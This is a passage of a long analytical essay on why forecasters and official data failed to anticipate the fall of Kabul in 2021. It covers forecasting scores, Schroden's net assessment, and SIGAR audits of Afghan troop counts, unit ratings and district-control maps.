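A forecast of 50% earns 0 and a forecast of 100% earns 100. Metaculus averages the score over the planned life of a question and counts the time after an early resolution as zero. The palace question was due to stay open for 1,641 days but was settled after 41, and the community's baseline score was 0.5. That works out at about 20 for each day it was open, which corresponds to a probability of about 57%. The average includes the last few days, when the prediction must have been rising fast, so the usual level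 in July was probably a bit lower and close to Hanania's figure. (The calculation assumes that Metaculus applied its present scoring rule to this old question.)

A forecast of 55% was right about the direction but gave very little information about August 2021. If the risk was constant from 1 August 2021 to the deadline in September 2026, a 55% chance over the whole period implies about a 1% chance for August 2021. Hanania's 75%, the middle of his range, implies about 2%. Both forecasters would have expected more of the risk to fall in the early months, so these figures understate the chance they would have given August, but neither published enough for a reader to calculate by how much.

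Metaculus asked directly about the date of Kabul's fall only when the collapse was well under way. *When will the Taliban take Kabul?* probably opened between 12 and 14 August, because its serial number falls between those of *Will the Taliban capture downtown Kandahar before the start of Ramadan?* (2021), which opened on 12 August, and *Will at least 2 US diplomats die or be captured* (2021), which opened on 14 August. The 77 forecasters ended with a median of 16 August, one day off, and put half of their probability between 14 and 21 August. Their forecast was much better than the 90 days that American analysts had mentioned on 11 August, but most of its accuracy may have come from updates made in the last hours.

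Good Judgment Open is a public forecasting website that grew out of Tetlock and Mellers's research. On 16 July it opened two questions that came closer to a test of timing. *Will the US fully evacuate or lose control of its embassy* (2021) had a deadline of 1 December and drew 91 forecasters. *Will Ashraf Ghani either flee Afghanistan or cease to be its president* (2021) had a deadline of 1 January 2022 and drew 85. Both closed as "yes" on 15 August with a final crowd forecast of 100%, which is as uninformative as Metaculus's 99%.

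The rankings of the best forecasters give a rough idea of what the crowd believed before then. Good Judgment Open ranks people by a relative Brier score. This appears to be a person's average Brier score minus the crowd's median, on a scale from 0 to 2 that adds the squared error on "yes" to the squared error on "no". The best relative score on the embassy question was −1.58. Since nobody's own score can be below 0, the median must have been at least 1.58:

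2 × (1 − p)² ≥ 1.58, so p ≤ 11%

The typical forecaster therefore gave the embassy's loss or evacuation an average chance of 11% or less over the month. The same reasoning gives 34% or less for Ghani's departure. These limits are wrong if the website scores people differently.

The rankings also suggest that a few people saw much more danger. The crowd's median score could not have exceeded 2, so the top forecaster on the embassy question scored at most 0.42, which means an average forecast of at least 54%. That person may have understood the war better than the other 90 forecasters, or may have been habitually pessimistic. They may also have joined only in the last days, if the website scores people only for the days on which they had a forecast in place.

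The table converts everything to the scale from 0 to 1 that the first section introduced.

| Event | Open or published from | Deadline | Forecast before the fall | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kabul falls (superforecasters) | July | 31 August 2021 | 6% | 0.88 |
| US embassy evacuated or lost (Good Judgment Open) | 16 July | 30 November 2021 | At most 11% | At least 0.79 |
| Ghani flees or leaves office (Good Judgment Open) | 16 July | 31 December 2021 | At most 34% | At least 0.43 |
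| Taliban capture the palace (Metaculus) | 5 July | 11 September 2026 | About 55% | About 0.20 |

The forecasts with later deadlines scored better. They did not all cover the same event, since an American embassy might have stayed open under the Taliban and Ghani might have resigned in favour of an interim government. Even so, the crowds had the same weakness as the agencies. They thought the Taliban would probably win eventually but were unlikely to win that summer.

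### How much one miss can prove

On this one question, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.88, much worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50% or the 0.49 for a rival who said 30%.

That is weak evidence that they were badly calibrated, because events with a 6% chance should happen about once in 17 times. If a perfectly calibrated group made 20 unrelated forecasts of 6%, there would be a 71% chance that at least one of the events happened, and critics would remember that one. Four or more would be stronger evidence of bad calibration, because a well-calibrated group would get that result only about 3% of the time. The low forecasts that people forget because nothing happened also count. For example, another crowd, the Metaculus community, gave a 10% chance to the capture or death of American diplomats. It did not happen, and the forecast's Brier score was 0.01.

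A single event can still help to choose between two forecasters. The fall of Kabul was five times as likely under the rival's forecast of 30% as under the superforecasters' 6%, so it favours the rival by a factor of five. A reader's conclusion should also depend on how much they trusted each forecast beforehand. Someone who favoured the superforecasters' number by four to one in July, because of their long record, should have favoured the rival's by five to four in September.

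If Kabul had held out, the same comparison would have favoured the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.3, because they gave that outcome 94% and the rival gave it 70%. A forecaster who gives low probabilities usually gains a little and occasionally loses a lot, and it takes a long record to tell whether the gains outweigh the losses.

The factor of five applies to a rival forecaster who published 30% beforehand and whom the reader chose for a reason other than the outcome. Among the 91 people who forecast the embassy question, a few were bound to give high numbers whatever the evidence, so choosing the most accurate one after the event partly selects for luck.

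It is also possible to ask what the July evidence would have had to look like for 6% to be a bad forecast. If the evidence supported a probability p and the forecaster said f, the expected Brier score is:

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second part is the same for every forecaster, so the better forecast is the one closer to p. The midpoint between 6% and 30% is 18%, so the superforecasters' 6% was better than the rival's 30% if the evidence in July supported less than an 18% chance that Kabul would fall before September, and worse if it supported more.

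Reasonable analysts could have given different forecasts in July. An analyst who gave the Taliban's early July pace even a one-in-five chance of continuing should have said about 20%. Since that pace had already slowed by mid-July, 10% was also defensible. A forecast of 6% is harder to defend, but the error in July was probably a few tens of percentage points rather than the near-total failure that a score of 0.88 suggests.

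### The dispute over rare events

Nassim Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, thinks that tournament scores are the wrong way to study disasters. He studies "fat-tailed" quantities, such as deaths in wars, for which a few extreme cases outweigh all the rest combined. In 2022 Taleb and several colleagues called the superforecasting programme a "masquerade" that tried to estimate extreme risks from what amounted to a sports contest. According to *False Dichotomy Alert*, by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, these critics doubt that getting small, near-term events right helps much if forecasters miss the very rare one that matters most. They also expect the usual measures of accuracy to break down when such events dominate.

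Tetlock and colleagues replied that the programme never had this goal. Its sponsors wanted better forecasts on questions that would soon be resolved, and the people who wrote the questions aimed for events with a chance of between 10% and 90%. Over four years and more than 400 questions, the superforecasting teams' average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of their competitors and comparison groups, which included a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. But Tetlock and colleagues conceded that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, and that no one had tested whether their selection and training could produce teams that adapt to extreme risks.

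The superforecasters gave the fall of Kabul a 6% chance, just outside the range for which the tournaments had tested their methods. Even so, Kabul looks less like a black swan than like an ordinary tournament question that a good team got wrong. The question had a date and a clear answer, the intelligence agencies had warned of a cascading collapse, and one of the original tournament questions was about the collapse of Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria. The miss therefore counts for more against the superforecasters than Taleb's argument would imply, since on his view they should never have been expected to do well.

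One of Taleb's complaints does apply to Kabul, because the Brier score distinguishes poorly between low probabilities. A forecaster who gave the city a 1% chance of falling would have scored 0.98, only slightly worse than the superforecasters' 0.88, although their probability was six times as high. A logarithmic score, which takes the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, separates the two forecasts more clearly. Tetlock and colleagues accept that research on extreme risks needs scores of this kind.

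The two sides also disagree about what a government should do when forecasters give a disaster a low probability. Taleb argues for precaution wherever a disaster could spread through a whole system. Tetlock and colleagues answer that nobody can prepare for every threat, so officials who choose among threats are using probabilities whether they admit it or not.

A comparison of two hypothetical groups, roughly matched to real superforecasters and ordinary forecasters, shows how skill affects the number of false alarms a cautious official must accept. An official who wants warning before 84% of real disasters must accept false alarms in 50% of the cases where nothing happens if the warnings come from superforecasters, and in 67% if they come from ordinary forecasters. To catch 99% of disasters, the official must accept false alarms in 90% of those cases with superforecasters and 96% with ordinary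 forecasters, so skill makes little difference at that level of caution.

Both arguments lead to much the same advice about the evacuation of Kabul, since even a 6% risk justified inexpensive preparations. One of the superforecasters working on Taiwan made the same point to Chivers about their 14% estimate, calling it "quite a big deal" because the outcome would be so bad. A reader who took 6% to mean "this will not happen" misread the forecast.

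Forecasters can also look accurate when change is rare, because a person who always predicts no change will be right nearly all the time. Someone who predicted at the start of every month from January 2002 that the Afghan government would survive the month would have been right 235 times out of 236. Tetlock and co-authors, in *Long range subjective probability*, revisited questions that experts had answered in 1988 and 1997 about changes in national borders and in which countries had nuclear weapons, the last of which could not be settled until 2022. A commentary, *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, reports that the forecasters classified over 90% of cases correctly in both areas, but that experts beat non-experts only on nuclear weapons.

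### Statistical models with other targets

Statistical early-warning systems might have avoided some of these problems, since they apply the same rule to every country, regardless of who has a stake in it. But the three best-known systems were built to predict or measure something other than the fall of a government to a rebel army.

The Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics funded by the CIA, came closest to modelling state collapse. Its main published model uses only four inputs to estimate the risk that a country will become unstable within two years: the type of regime, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring countries, and official discrimination against minorities. Its definition of instability includes civil wars and the collapse of central authority. But the model predicts the start of instability in fairly stable countries, so it was poorly suited to Afghanistan,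 which had been at war for decades.

ViEWS, a project of researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, forecasts deaths in conflict month by month up to three years ahead, using past fighting, politics, population and economic conditions. Its early forecasts covered only Africa. Even a perfect forecast of deaths would have been a poor guide to whether Kabul would fall, because a city that surrenders without a battle adds almost nothing to the count, and the drop in deaths when a war ends can look like an improvement.

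The Fragile States Index, published by the American non-profit Fund for Peace, scores each country out of ten on twelve indicators, including the security forces, divisions among the elite, public services and outside intervention, and adds up the scores. It is not a forecast. Afghanistan was among the worst-scoring countries year after year. This was correct but almost useless for predicting when the state would collapse, because the index hardly changes from one year to the next and so gave no sign that 2021 would differ from 2015.

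None of the three is known to have published odds on a Taliban takeover in 2021. They rely largely on conditions that change slowly, such as infant mortality and regime type. What changed that summer was the American presence and what soldiers expected other soldiers to do, and neither was an input to the Task Force model. A model could include a planned troop withdrawal, but estimating its effect would require many past withdrawals, and there are few.

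### Schroden's comparison of the two armies

In January 2021 Jonathan Schroden, a military analyst at the research organisation CNA, asked which side would be stronger if all American troops left. He used a net assessment, which compares two opponents factor by factor and then weighs the results together. His five factors were size, material resources, external support, how each side used its forces, and cohesion.

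Schroden revised the usual comparison of the two sides' size, which was 352,000 government troops and police to about 60,000 Taliban, a ratio of nearly six to one. Only 288,702 of the government's posts were filled in July 2020. He left out the air force, counted 60% of the army as combat troops and assumed that 90% of them were present on a given day, which left about 96,000 soldiers. A similar calculation gave about 83,000 police on patrol, which he compared with the Taliban's local militias of about 90,000. Schroden concluded that the government's fighting force was about one and a half times the size of the Taliban's, and that the forces each side used to hold territory were roughly equal.

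Most of the remaining factors favoured the Taliban. The government had aircraft, artillery and armoured vehicles but could not pay for them, whereas the Taliban were cheap to run and had several sources of income. The army and police were spread across more than 10,000 fixed checkpoints, while the Taliban had steadily taken the countryside and effectively surrounded about 16 of the 34 provincial capitals.

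To assess cohesion, Schroden used the political scientist Jasen Castillo's theory, which predicts how long an army will hold together from how firmly the regime controls its society and how much independence it gives its military. Afghanistan's government had little control and gave its commanders little independence, which made the ANDSF what Castillo calls an "apathetic" military. Such an army falls apart quickly once defeat starts to look likely, and only its best units fight hard. The ANDSF's high desertion and repeated loss of checkpoints fitted this description. Schroden rated the Taliban as highly cohesive, but acknowledged that some people would object to applying Castillo's theory, which was designed for national armies, to insurgents.

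His overall verdict was a slight military advantage for the Taliban, which would grow faster and faster after a withdrawal. Schroden did not publish weights for the factors. A simple tally, with one point for a slight advantage and two for a strong one, shows how much the verdict depended on cohesion:

| Factor | Advantage | Points for the Taliban |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Slight, ANDSF | −1 |
| Funding compared with needs | Strong, Taliban | +2 |
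| Technology | Strong, ANDSF | −2 |
| External support | Draw | 0 |
| Use of forces | Slight, Taliban | +1 |
| Cohesion | Strong, Taliban | +2 |
| **Total** | **Slight, Taliban** | **+2** |

Without cohesion the total is zero. An analyst who compared only troops, money, equipment, allies and strategy would have called it an even match.

Adding up the factors probably still understates the importance of cohesion, because it lets helicopters make up for soldiers who do not want to fight. In battle they mostly cannot, since a helicopter is worth nothing to the side that abandons it. Multiplying the factors may be better. If fewer than 62.5% of the government's 96,000 soldiers will fight, they no longer outnumber the 60,000 Taliban. At 30%, the Taliban outnumber them by about two to one.

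A single rating also concealed a difference in external support. Schroden called this factor a draw because both sides depended heavily on foreigners, the Taliban for sanctuaries in Pakistan and the government for money, advisers and maintenance contractors from the United States and its allies. But Pakistan had no plan to withdraw its support, whereas the Doha agreement required the American advisers and contractors to leave within months, so support that was even in January would be far from even by the summer. Schroden saw this, and it was one reason he expected the Taliban's advantage to snowball. Without American maintenance, aircraft would break down and crews would strip some of them for parts to keep others flying. Congress might also stop sending money without American officials there to oversee it.

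This was one of the best public forecasts of how the ANDSF would fail. It cannot have a Brier score because it contains no date or probability. A slight advantage that compounds could mean a collapse in six months or in five years, depending on the rate. Schroden's advice also fit poorly with his analysis. He recommended recruiting up to the authorised 352,000, partly because a larger force might withstand more desertions, but new recruits to an apathetic army might well desert too.

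Other writers comparing the same two forces reached the opposite conclusion. ClearanceJobs' *ANDSF Versus the Taliban Militia if Peace Talks Fail* (2021), published the same month on a careers website for people with security clearances, predicted that the ANDSF would "eventually win a very long and bloody war". On 4 August, two days before the first provincial capital fell, Business Recorder's *How do the Afghan forces and the Taliban compare?* (2021) reported that a Taliban victory was "far from guaranteed". It used Schroden's estimate of 180,000 government combat personnel, which did not by itself show that he expected the Taliban to be stronger.

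In *Lessons from the Collapse of Afghanistan's Security Forces*, Schroden later called for future assessments to put greater emphasis on morale and other non-material factors. His own earlier assessment had rated cohesion as a strong Taliban advantage, but it had no way to measure how close the army was to breaking. Desertion figures and checkpoint losses had looked bad for years while the army held together, and they did not clearly show how bad they would have to get before it collapsed.

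## Audits of the numbers on troops, unit quality and territory

Schroden based his comparison of the two armies on official figures for the ANDSF, and President Biden cited similar figures in July 2021 when he defended the withdrawal. American and NATO headquarters kept three main data series on the number of government soldiers and police, the quality of their units, and the number of districts the government held. Auditors and outside analysts found serious faults in all three. For a forecaster, whether an error stays constant can matter more than its size. A forecaster can still detect desertions from a headcount that is always 40% too high, but not from one that keeps rising while the army dissolves.

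### From 300,000 troops to an unknown number

On 8 July 2021 Biden put the ANDSF at "nearly 300,000 current serving members". The payroll total was close to that, at about 287,000. It combined 175,195 records in February for the Ministry of Defense, which ran the army and the air force, with 111,850 police listed in June. To work out how many could fight, an analyst had to decide how to treat the police and then subtract entries for people who did not exist, had left or had never finished training.

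The police made up 39% of the total. The American military saw them mainly as a force for fighting insurgents, so leaving them out altogether would understate the government's strength. But their reported numbers barely changed during the Taliban offensive. According to Defense Department data in SIGAR's 2023 report on the collapse, the payroll listed 111,850 police on 24 June, with 96.5% (about 107,900) present for duty. Over the next seven weeks the Taliban overran much of the country, yet on 14 August, the day before Kabul fell, the payroll listed 112,924 police, with 93.5% (about 105,600) present.

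Some of the names belonged to ghost soldiers, people on the payroll who did not exist or did not serve, and whose pay somebody else could pocket. In the best-known figure for the police, SIGAR estimated that about $300 million a year went to police whose existence nobody could verify. This is not an estimate of theft, since a 2015 SIGAR audit with a similar sum in its title described salaries based on "partially verified or reconciled data", which would include those of real officers with poor paperwork.

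Attrition is the share of a force that leaves each year through desertion, death, injury or the end of a contract. In 2017 SIGAR reported that the army lost an average of a third of its members a year and the police lost a fifth. At that rate, an army of 175,000 needs about 58,000 recruits a year to stay the same size, and about a third of its soldiers have served for less than a year. The reported rates may be too low, because a commander who keeps drawing a deserter's pay has no reason to report him gone. SIGAR found no specific rates in more recent reporting, and neither the payroll nor the attrition figures show how many replacements had completed their training.

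The lowest estimate comes from Khalid Payenda, a former finance minister, who put the number of available troops at 40,000 to 50,000. If he was right, about five out of every six names on the payroll did not correspond to an available soldier. This is one man's estimate, and although a finance minister is well placed to know about false payrolls, he is not an obvious authority on how many soldiers were at their posts.

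| Step | Number | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and police on the payroll, 2021 | About 287,000 | Payroll records |
| Army and air force only | About 175,000 | Payroll records |
| Army and air force records with visible errors | Up to about 16,000 | SIGAR's check of the records |
| Ghost soldiers with plausible records | Unknown | No reliable count |
| Real soldiers who were absent or had deserted | Unknown | Attendance reports from their own units |
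| Replacements who had not finished training | Unknown | No reliable count |
| Soldiers and police available to fight | 40,000 to 50,000 | Payenda's estimate |

The unknown rows could account for nearly all of the difference between the top and bottom of the table, or for much less.

### Why the payroll system could not count soldiers

The Defense Department ordered the Afghan Personnel and Pay System in 2016, largely to get rid of ghost soldiers, and reported spending $64.8 million on it. The system was designed to prevent duplicate records and records for invented people by checking each recruit's fingerprints or other biometric data against a national database. It would then match each record to an authorised post in a unit. Every month the unit would enter attendance, the software would calculate the pay, and a bank would send the money to the soldier's own account.

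SIGAR's *DOD's Salary Payments to the Afghan Ministry of Defense* (2022) explains how most of these safeguards failed. The software never had an electronic link to the biometric database, so clerks typed in the details and staff compared the two databases by hand. American and Afghan officials did not sign an agreement to build the link until February 2021. They expected to finish it that September, but the government fell in August.

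SIGAR's auditors compared the payroll records with the biometric data and found 7,714 identity numbers that appeared only in the payroll records. They also found 7,100 duplicate national identity numbers and 1,009 invalid ones, such as "X" and "0". Two soldiers were listed as born in 1900, and another as joining the army in 2050.

The three main faults affected about 15,800 records, or 9% of the total, if no record had more than one of them. This figure is a poor guide to the number of ghosts, because a real soldier would fail the test if a clerk mistyped his number, and an invented soldier with a unique and believable number could pass. The command that ran the system said its own biometric checks had removed more than 20,000 people, but it gave SIGAR no documents to support this.

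The link between soldiers and authorised posts was also unreliable. Of the 750 units in the July 2019 payroll report, 104 were not on the official list of units. Attendance figures depended on Afghan reports, which the Americans could no longer check after the pandemic stopped inspections and the command moved its work to Qatar.

In some months the payroll did not measure the size of the army. In November 2019 the command authorised about $87.8 million for two months' salaries, which it calculated by multiplying an average payment of $487.79 by the 180,000 people it expected to find in the system. An analyst could not use that payment as evidence of 180,000 soldiers, because the command had assumed the number.

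Two documents produced by the same software could also give very different totals. For April 2019, the monthly payroll report showed 74,560 people who qualified for basic pay, while the list of people for the banks to pay had 181,384 entries. The gap in May was almost as large. Defense Department officials said such differences could arise when the ministry reorganised its units, because anyone without an authorised post at the end of the month temporarily lost eligibility. That explanation is plausible, so the lower figure cannot be taken as the army's true size. SIGAR asked for the back-pay records that might have confirmed the explanation but did not receive them.

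Some of the errors could make the army look smaller. Recruits in basic training had no post yet, so the command paid some of them outside the system. Soldiers also went unpaid. Between January and September 2020, people registered in the system earned about $354 million, but SIGAR could not confirm that almost $55 million of it, or 16%, reached their bank accounts. Some of this money may have gone to "trusted agents", officials who collected wages in cash and handed them out, sometimes after keeping as much as half. If the unpaid soldiers were real, the pay system's failures also weakened the army.

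The Defense Department defended the system as a difficult project that had helped to reduce corruption. It blamed much of the remaining trouble on the Afghan ministries, which could alter payment lists after the software produced them, but its officials agreed that the Afghan Ministry of Defense's troop numbers were unreliable. Senior Afghan officials in Kabul had to ask American contractors for data about their own forces, according to SIGAR's *Collapse of the Afghan National Defense and Security Forces* (2022).

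Defense Department officials told SIGAR that the payroll gave them their first indication that desertions and unauthorised absences had risen after Ramadan, which ended on 12 May 2021. A forecaster could have learned more from that change than from the payroll total, although the police figures for the same summer show that the payroll might reflect little of even a much larger change.

### Four ways to rate a unit

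Unit ratings might have made up for an inaccurate headcount, because an adviser who works with a battalion can see whether its soldiers turn up and fight. The American military and its allies rated Afghan units throughout the war, but they replaced the rating system three times. The second system's labels changed while it was in use, and the table gives the final ones.

| System | In use | Highest rating | Lowest rating |
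|---|---|---|---|
| Capability Milestone | July 2005 to April 2010 | Mission capable, may need specified assistance | May be capable of parts of a mission, reliant on support |
| Commander's Unit Assessment Tool | April 2010 to July 2013 | Independent with advisors | Established |
| Regional status report | September 2013 to January 2015 | Fully capable | Established |
| Monthly assessment reports | From January 2015 | Sustainable | In development |

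The Capability Milestone system measured only inputs and outputs, so a badly led but fully equipped unit could score well. It also gave Afghan units a reason not to improve, since a better rating meant losing coalition support. Its successors relied more on advisers' judgment, but SIGAR found that American assessments still failed to capture leadership, cohesion, corruption and dependence on American support.

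The Commander's Unit Assessment Tool covered the years when the United States had the most troops in Afghanistan and was preparing to hand over the fighting. Its labels changed as follows:

| Date | Highest | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2010 | Effective with advisors | Effective with assistance | Dependent on coalition forces | Barely effective | Ineffective |
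| July and September 2010 | Independent | Effective with advisors | Effective with assistance | Dependent on coalition forces | Ineffective |
| October 2010 | Independent | Effective with advisors | Effective with assistance | Developing | Established |
| August 2011 | Independent with advisors | Effective with advisors | Effective with assistance | Developing with partners | Established |

(The text of SIGAR's report gives "independent with advisors" as the top label in April 2010 as well, but its chart, which the table follows, does not.)

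Suppose that in April 2010 advisers rated 20 battalions "effective with advisors" and ten "ineffective", and that none of the 30 got better or worse over the following year. In July the first 20 would have dropped from the highest grade to the second-highest, and in October the other ten would have become "established". The number of battalions in the top grade would have fallen from 20 to zero, wrongly suggesting a decline, and the number rated "ineffective" would have fallen from ten to zero, wrongly suggesting an improvement.

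This is why a new scale breaks a time series. When ratings change after the switch, the change may come from the units, the scale or both, and the ratings alone don't show how much comes from each. Statisticians can repair the break by rating the same units on both scales for a while and working out how to convert one to the other. The dates in the first table leave no time for that, because each system stopped in or before the month the next one began.

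SIGAR concluded that the military used these systems to create an illusion of progress. The October 2010 change supports that view, since it removed the only label that indicated failure. The July 2010 change fits less well, because adding "independent" at the top made the highest grade harder to reach. Overall, the changes still made ratings more favourable, and by August 2011 a unit could get the top grade while it still had foreign advisers.

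That last change did the most damage to forecasts of what would happen after an American withdrawal. "Independent with advisors" describes how a unit performs with Americans present, so even perfectly honest ratings would not have shown how it would perform without them in 2021.

The raters had problems of their own. Many of them were judging units that they had helped to train. They usually stayed for six to twelve months, of which up to three could go on building a working relationship with the Afghans, so a unit's rating might change simply because a new adviser had arrived. And there were too few of them. In 2008 and 2009 the American military filled only about a third of the places it needed in the training teams that lived with Afghan units. (What people said about pressure to report success belongs to the next section.)

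### Counting districts

Territory looks like a better measure because it reflects what an army has achieved. From late 2015, the NATO mission's regional commands judged whether each district was contested or under the "control or influence" of the government or the insurgents. SIGAR's staff acknowledge in SIGAR's *Operation Oversight Ep 13 Transcript* that these judgments were somewhat subjective. The number of districts was also in doubt. Stars and Stripes' *Coalition stops assessing who controls parts of Afghanistan, watchdog says* reported that the mission counted 407, although officially there were fewer.

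Unlike the unit ratings, this series showed a decline. The government's share of districts fell from 72% in November 2015 to 54% in October 2018, according to KCUR (2019). Its share of the population in October 2018 was higher, at 63.5%, according to Dawn's *US military stops tracking key metric on Afghan war*. Counting people instead of districts therefore raised the government's share by about ten percentage points. The population figure was important to commanders. In November 2017 General John Nicholson, who then led the mission, predicted that the government would control 80% of the population within two years, according to Army Times' *Classified or nonexistent* (2019).

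The Long War Journal's map gave the government a much smaller share than the official split in the table, which comes from the Daily Herald. Swarajya's *As Taliban continues to gain ground, US military stops publishing data* reported the Journal's 2019 count as 141 districts under the government, 51 under the Taliban and 205 contested.

| Source | Government | Contested | Taliban or other insurgents |
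|---|---|---|---|
| NATO mission, October 2018 | 54% | 34% | 12% |
| Long War Journal, 2019 | 36% | 52% | 13% |

The two sources almost agreed about the Taliban but disagreed about where government influence ended and contested territory began. If soldiers held a district centre while the Taliban taxed the villages around it, an official and a sceptic could reasonably disagree about which category the district belonged in.

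Much of the later change also took place in the contested districts. *Lessons from the Collapse of Afghanistan's Security Forces* reports that in April 2021 the Long War Journal counted 129 districts under the government and 73 under the Taliban, which left about 205, or about half the total, contested. The contested category did not show which side a district was leaning toward. By 31 July the government had lost a net 56 districts, and the number of contested districts had fallen by about 92.

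The best public map of Taliban control barely changed in the weeks before the collapse. The Long War Journal counted 221 districts under the Taliban on 15 July and, according to Schroden (2021) in *The Challenges of Mapping Taliban Control in Afghanistan*, 223 on 31 July. At that rate, the Taliban would have needed about four more years to take the remaining 184, but they captured their first provincial capital within a week of the second count. They had turned from rural districts to the cities, and the map could not show the significance of this shift because it counted a mountain district the same as Kandahar.

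Schroden, who had studied such maps for more than a decade, listed several faults in the Long War Journal's version. Its definition of control was questionable, its compilers could not see the places they were judging, and news reports were more likely to record a Taliban capture than a government recapture. That last fault would make the Taliban look stronger than they were, while the official count probably understated their strength.

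The same problems dated back to Vietnam, where American advisers graded more than 10,000 hamlets from A to E. Analysts turned the letters into numbers and averaged them, so a district with five Cs scored the same as one with two As, one C and two Es, although the second had two hamlets full of active guerrillas. In Afghanistan in 2010, at least three American headquarters and agencies drew rival district maps. Two of them typically disagreed, even though they supposedly relied on the same intelligence reports.

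Schroden's article also gives reason not to expect too much from better data. On 1 August 2021, two weeks before Kabul fell, he asked whether the country was on the brink of collapse and answered "probably not", because the Taliban were much better at taking countryside than cities. He understood the faults in the maps well, and he was right that they left out the difference between town and country, but he misjudged what would happen when the Taliban reached the towns.

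### How the figures disappeared from public view

In January 2018 the mission told SIGAR not to publish the official district figures. It reversed the order on 15 February and said the order had been an error, according to SIGAR (2018). When the mission ended the district assessments in 2019, SIGAR learned that the mission's commander was not getting district-level data from any other product.

Schroden links that decision to the mission's change of strategy from protecting the population to putting military pressure on the Taliban, which meant that a count of districts no longer matched its aims. Bill Roggio, who ran the Long War Journal's map, thought the military had dropped the measure because it showed that the military was failing. The decline in the figures fits Roggio's suspicion but does not prove it, and both explanations could be true. SIGAR objected that the control data had been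 the "only unclassified metric" from the mission that consistently tracked security on the ground, as VOA reported.

U.S. intelligence agencies still made their own district assessments, according to a Defense Department report that the Afghan Studies Center (2019) quoted in June 2019, and the report included one of them in its classified appendix. The CIA later stopped making its own yearly assessment. Its reasons are unclear, though the loss of American bases would have made the work harder.

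By 2019 the military had also classified or withheld figures on Afghan casualties, according to Army Times, and on the readiness of Afghan units, according to KCUR. Casualties and readiness bear more directly on whether an army will collapse than the number of people on its payroll does. Outside forecasters mostly had only the headcount and the Long War Journal's map to work with.

Comparing the agencies' forecasts with those on public forecasting websites gives a rough test of how much the missing figures mattered. Officials with security clearances could still see classified district assessments in 2019, and presumably the casualty and readiness figures too. If those had been enough to predict a collapse in the summer of 2021, the agencies should have clearly beaten the websites, but they did not. Either the classified figures had the same faults as the published ones, or even good figures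 of this kind are little help in predicting when a government will collapse.

### The Defense Department's reply

The Defense Department answered SIGAR's 2023 report in a short letter from Rebecca Zimmerman, the deputy assistant secretary responsible for Afghanistan. She wrote that the report contained important insights, but she also made three objections, all of which SIGAR rejected.

Zimmerman denied that Washington had failed to tell the Afghan government about its plans. She wrote that American officials had kept talking to Afghan leaders throughout 2020 and 2021 and had reassured them that the ANDSF was "a very capable force". SIGAR replied that she was confusing what American officials had said with how the Afghans had understood it. Many senior Afghans had refused to believe that the United States would leave completely, and mixed signals from Washington had encouraged their disbelief.

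She also disputed the claim that the Americans had modelled the ANDSF on their own army. She argued that it had become a light infantry force with a capable air force, and that this suited a war against insurgents. SIGAR pointed to $18.6 billion spent on arms and equipment, including hundreds of howitzers and 24,000 armoured Humvees.

The angriest exchange was over whether the department had cooperated. Zimmerman said that her staff had answered every question from the report's lead author and had offered to keep meeting, but that he had not followed up. SIGAR called this "simply false". It had sent 21 questions in November 2021, due back in a month, and said that the department began to supply limited records eight months late. In *Testimony of John F. Sopko* (Sopko, 2023), the head of SIGAR told Congress that the department's refusal to respond had delayed the work by months. But SIGAR's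 own interim report of May 2022 mentions two meetings at which defence officials gave comments and documents, so the department seems to have helped informally while avoiding a formal answer.

None of the department's objections concerned the troop counts, the unit ratings or the district figures. The department may not have agreed with the criticism of these data, but it had a chance to defend them and did not. It had already conceded the point about the army's strength in its comments on the payroll audit.

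Zimmerman's letter also confirms, probably unintentionally, that until the last year of the war American officials were telling Afghan leaders that their army was capable. The officials may not have believed this, since they had an obvious motive to keep up an ally's morale.

### Whether forecasters relied on the numbers

An audit can show that a number was wrong or impossible to verify, but only an examination of how a forecast was made can show whether the forecaster believed the number or would have made a better forecast without it. SIGAR relied only on unclassified information and more than 40 interviews for its 2023 report, so its staff could not trace how the intelligence agencies used the data.

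Schroden's January 2021 comparison, one forecast whose workings are public, depended on the official count. If only half of the army's combat soldiers had been present on a given day, instead of the 90% he assumed, his estimate of 96,000 would have fallen to about 53,000. That is fewer than the Taliban's 60,000, so the government would have lost its advantage in size, one of the few it had. He could not have determined from the available data which assumption was right. The police were still reporting attendance of 93.5% on the last day before the fall.

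Other forecasters evidently discounted the figures. The CIA's specialists had been pessimistic about the Afghan state since at least 2012, when the army's reported size was growing. SIGAR had been publishing audits of doubtful payrolls since 2015, so anyone who followed the war could have known that the reported strength of 300,000 was too high.

Ghost soldiers are also a weak explanation for the timing of the collapse, since the army had them in 2015 and 2019 and did not collapse then. If their share stayed about the same, they can help explain why the ANDSF was weaker than it looked, but not why it fell apart in August 2021 rather than two years earlier or later. Forecasts of the date suffered more from figures that showed little sign of the coming collapse. In the last weeks, the police count rose, the district map barely changed, and there was no public rating of units to show that garrisons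 were making deals with the Taliban, which a later section examines.

Shortly before it closed, SIGAR concluded in *Seventeen Years of Reconstruction Oversight* (2025) that the collapse exposed "a fragility concealed by years of confident assertions of progress". Over its lifetime, it had identified 1,911 weaknesses in how agencies controlled their programmes, with poor information and unreliable data forming one of the six main categories. That total covers the whole reconstruction effort, from schools to power lines, so it provides no precise information about the army.

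The verdict seems to conflict with SIGAR's 2023 statement that the eventual collapse of the ANDSF "was predictable", since it is not obvious who could have predicted the collapse if assertions of progress had hidden the army's fragility. Both can be true if SIGAR meant that people who distrusted the official figures could foresee the defeat, while those who accepted them could not. But SIGAR published no forecast of its own with a date or a probability, and auditors who look back on a disaster tend to find the warning signs more obvious than they were at the time.

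A later inquiry would struggle to determine how inaccurate the headcount was. Defense Department officials told SIGAR that the payroll and biometric databases were lost in the withdrawal. The week of records from February 2021 that the auditors obtained may be the best remaining evidence of who was in the Afghan army that year.

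## Interviews and testimony on pressure to report progress

Auditors can seldom explain why people kept reporting a wrong figure. Investigators also questioned many of the officers, diplomats and aid workers who had produced or relied on the figures, and who often answered that their superiors wanted to hear about progress. If so, leaders in Washington may have misjudged how long the Afghan state would last because their subordinates had left out the worst news.

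### Who gave evidence, and on what terms

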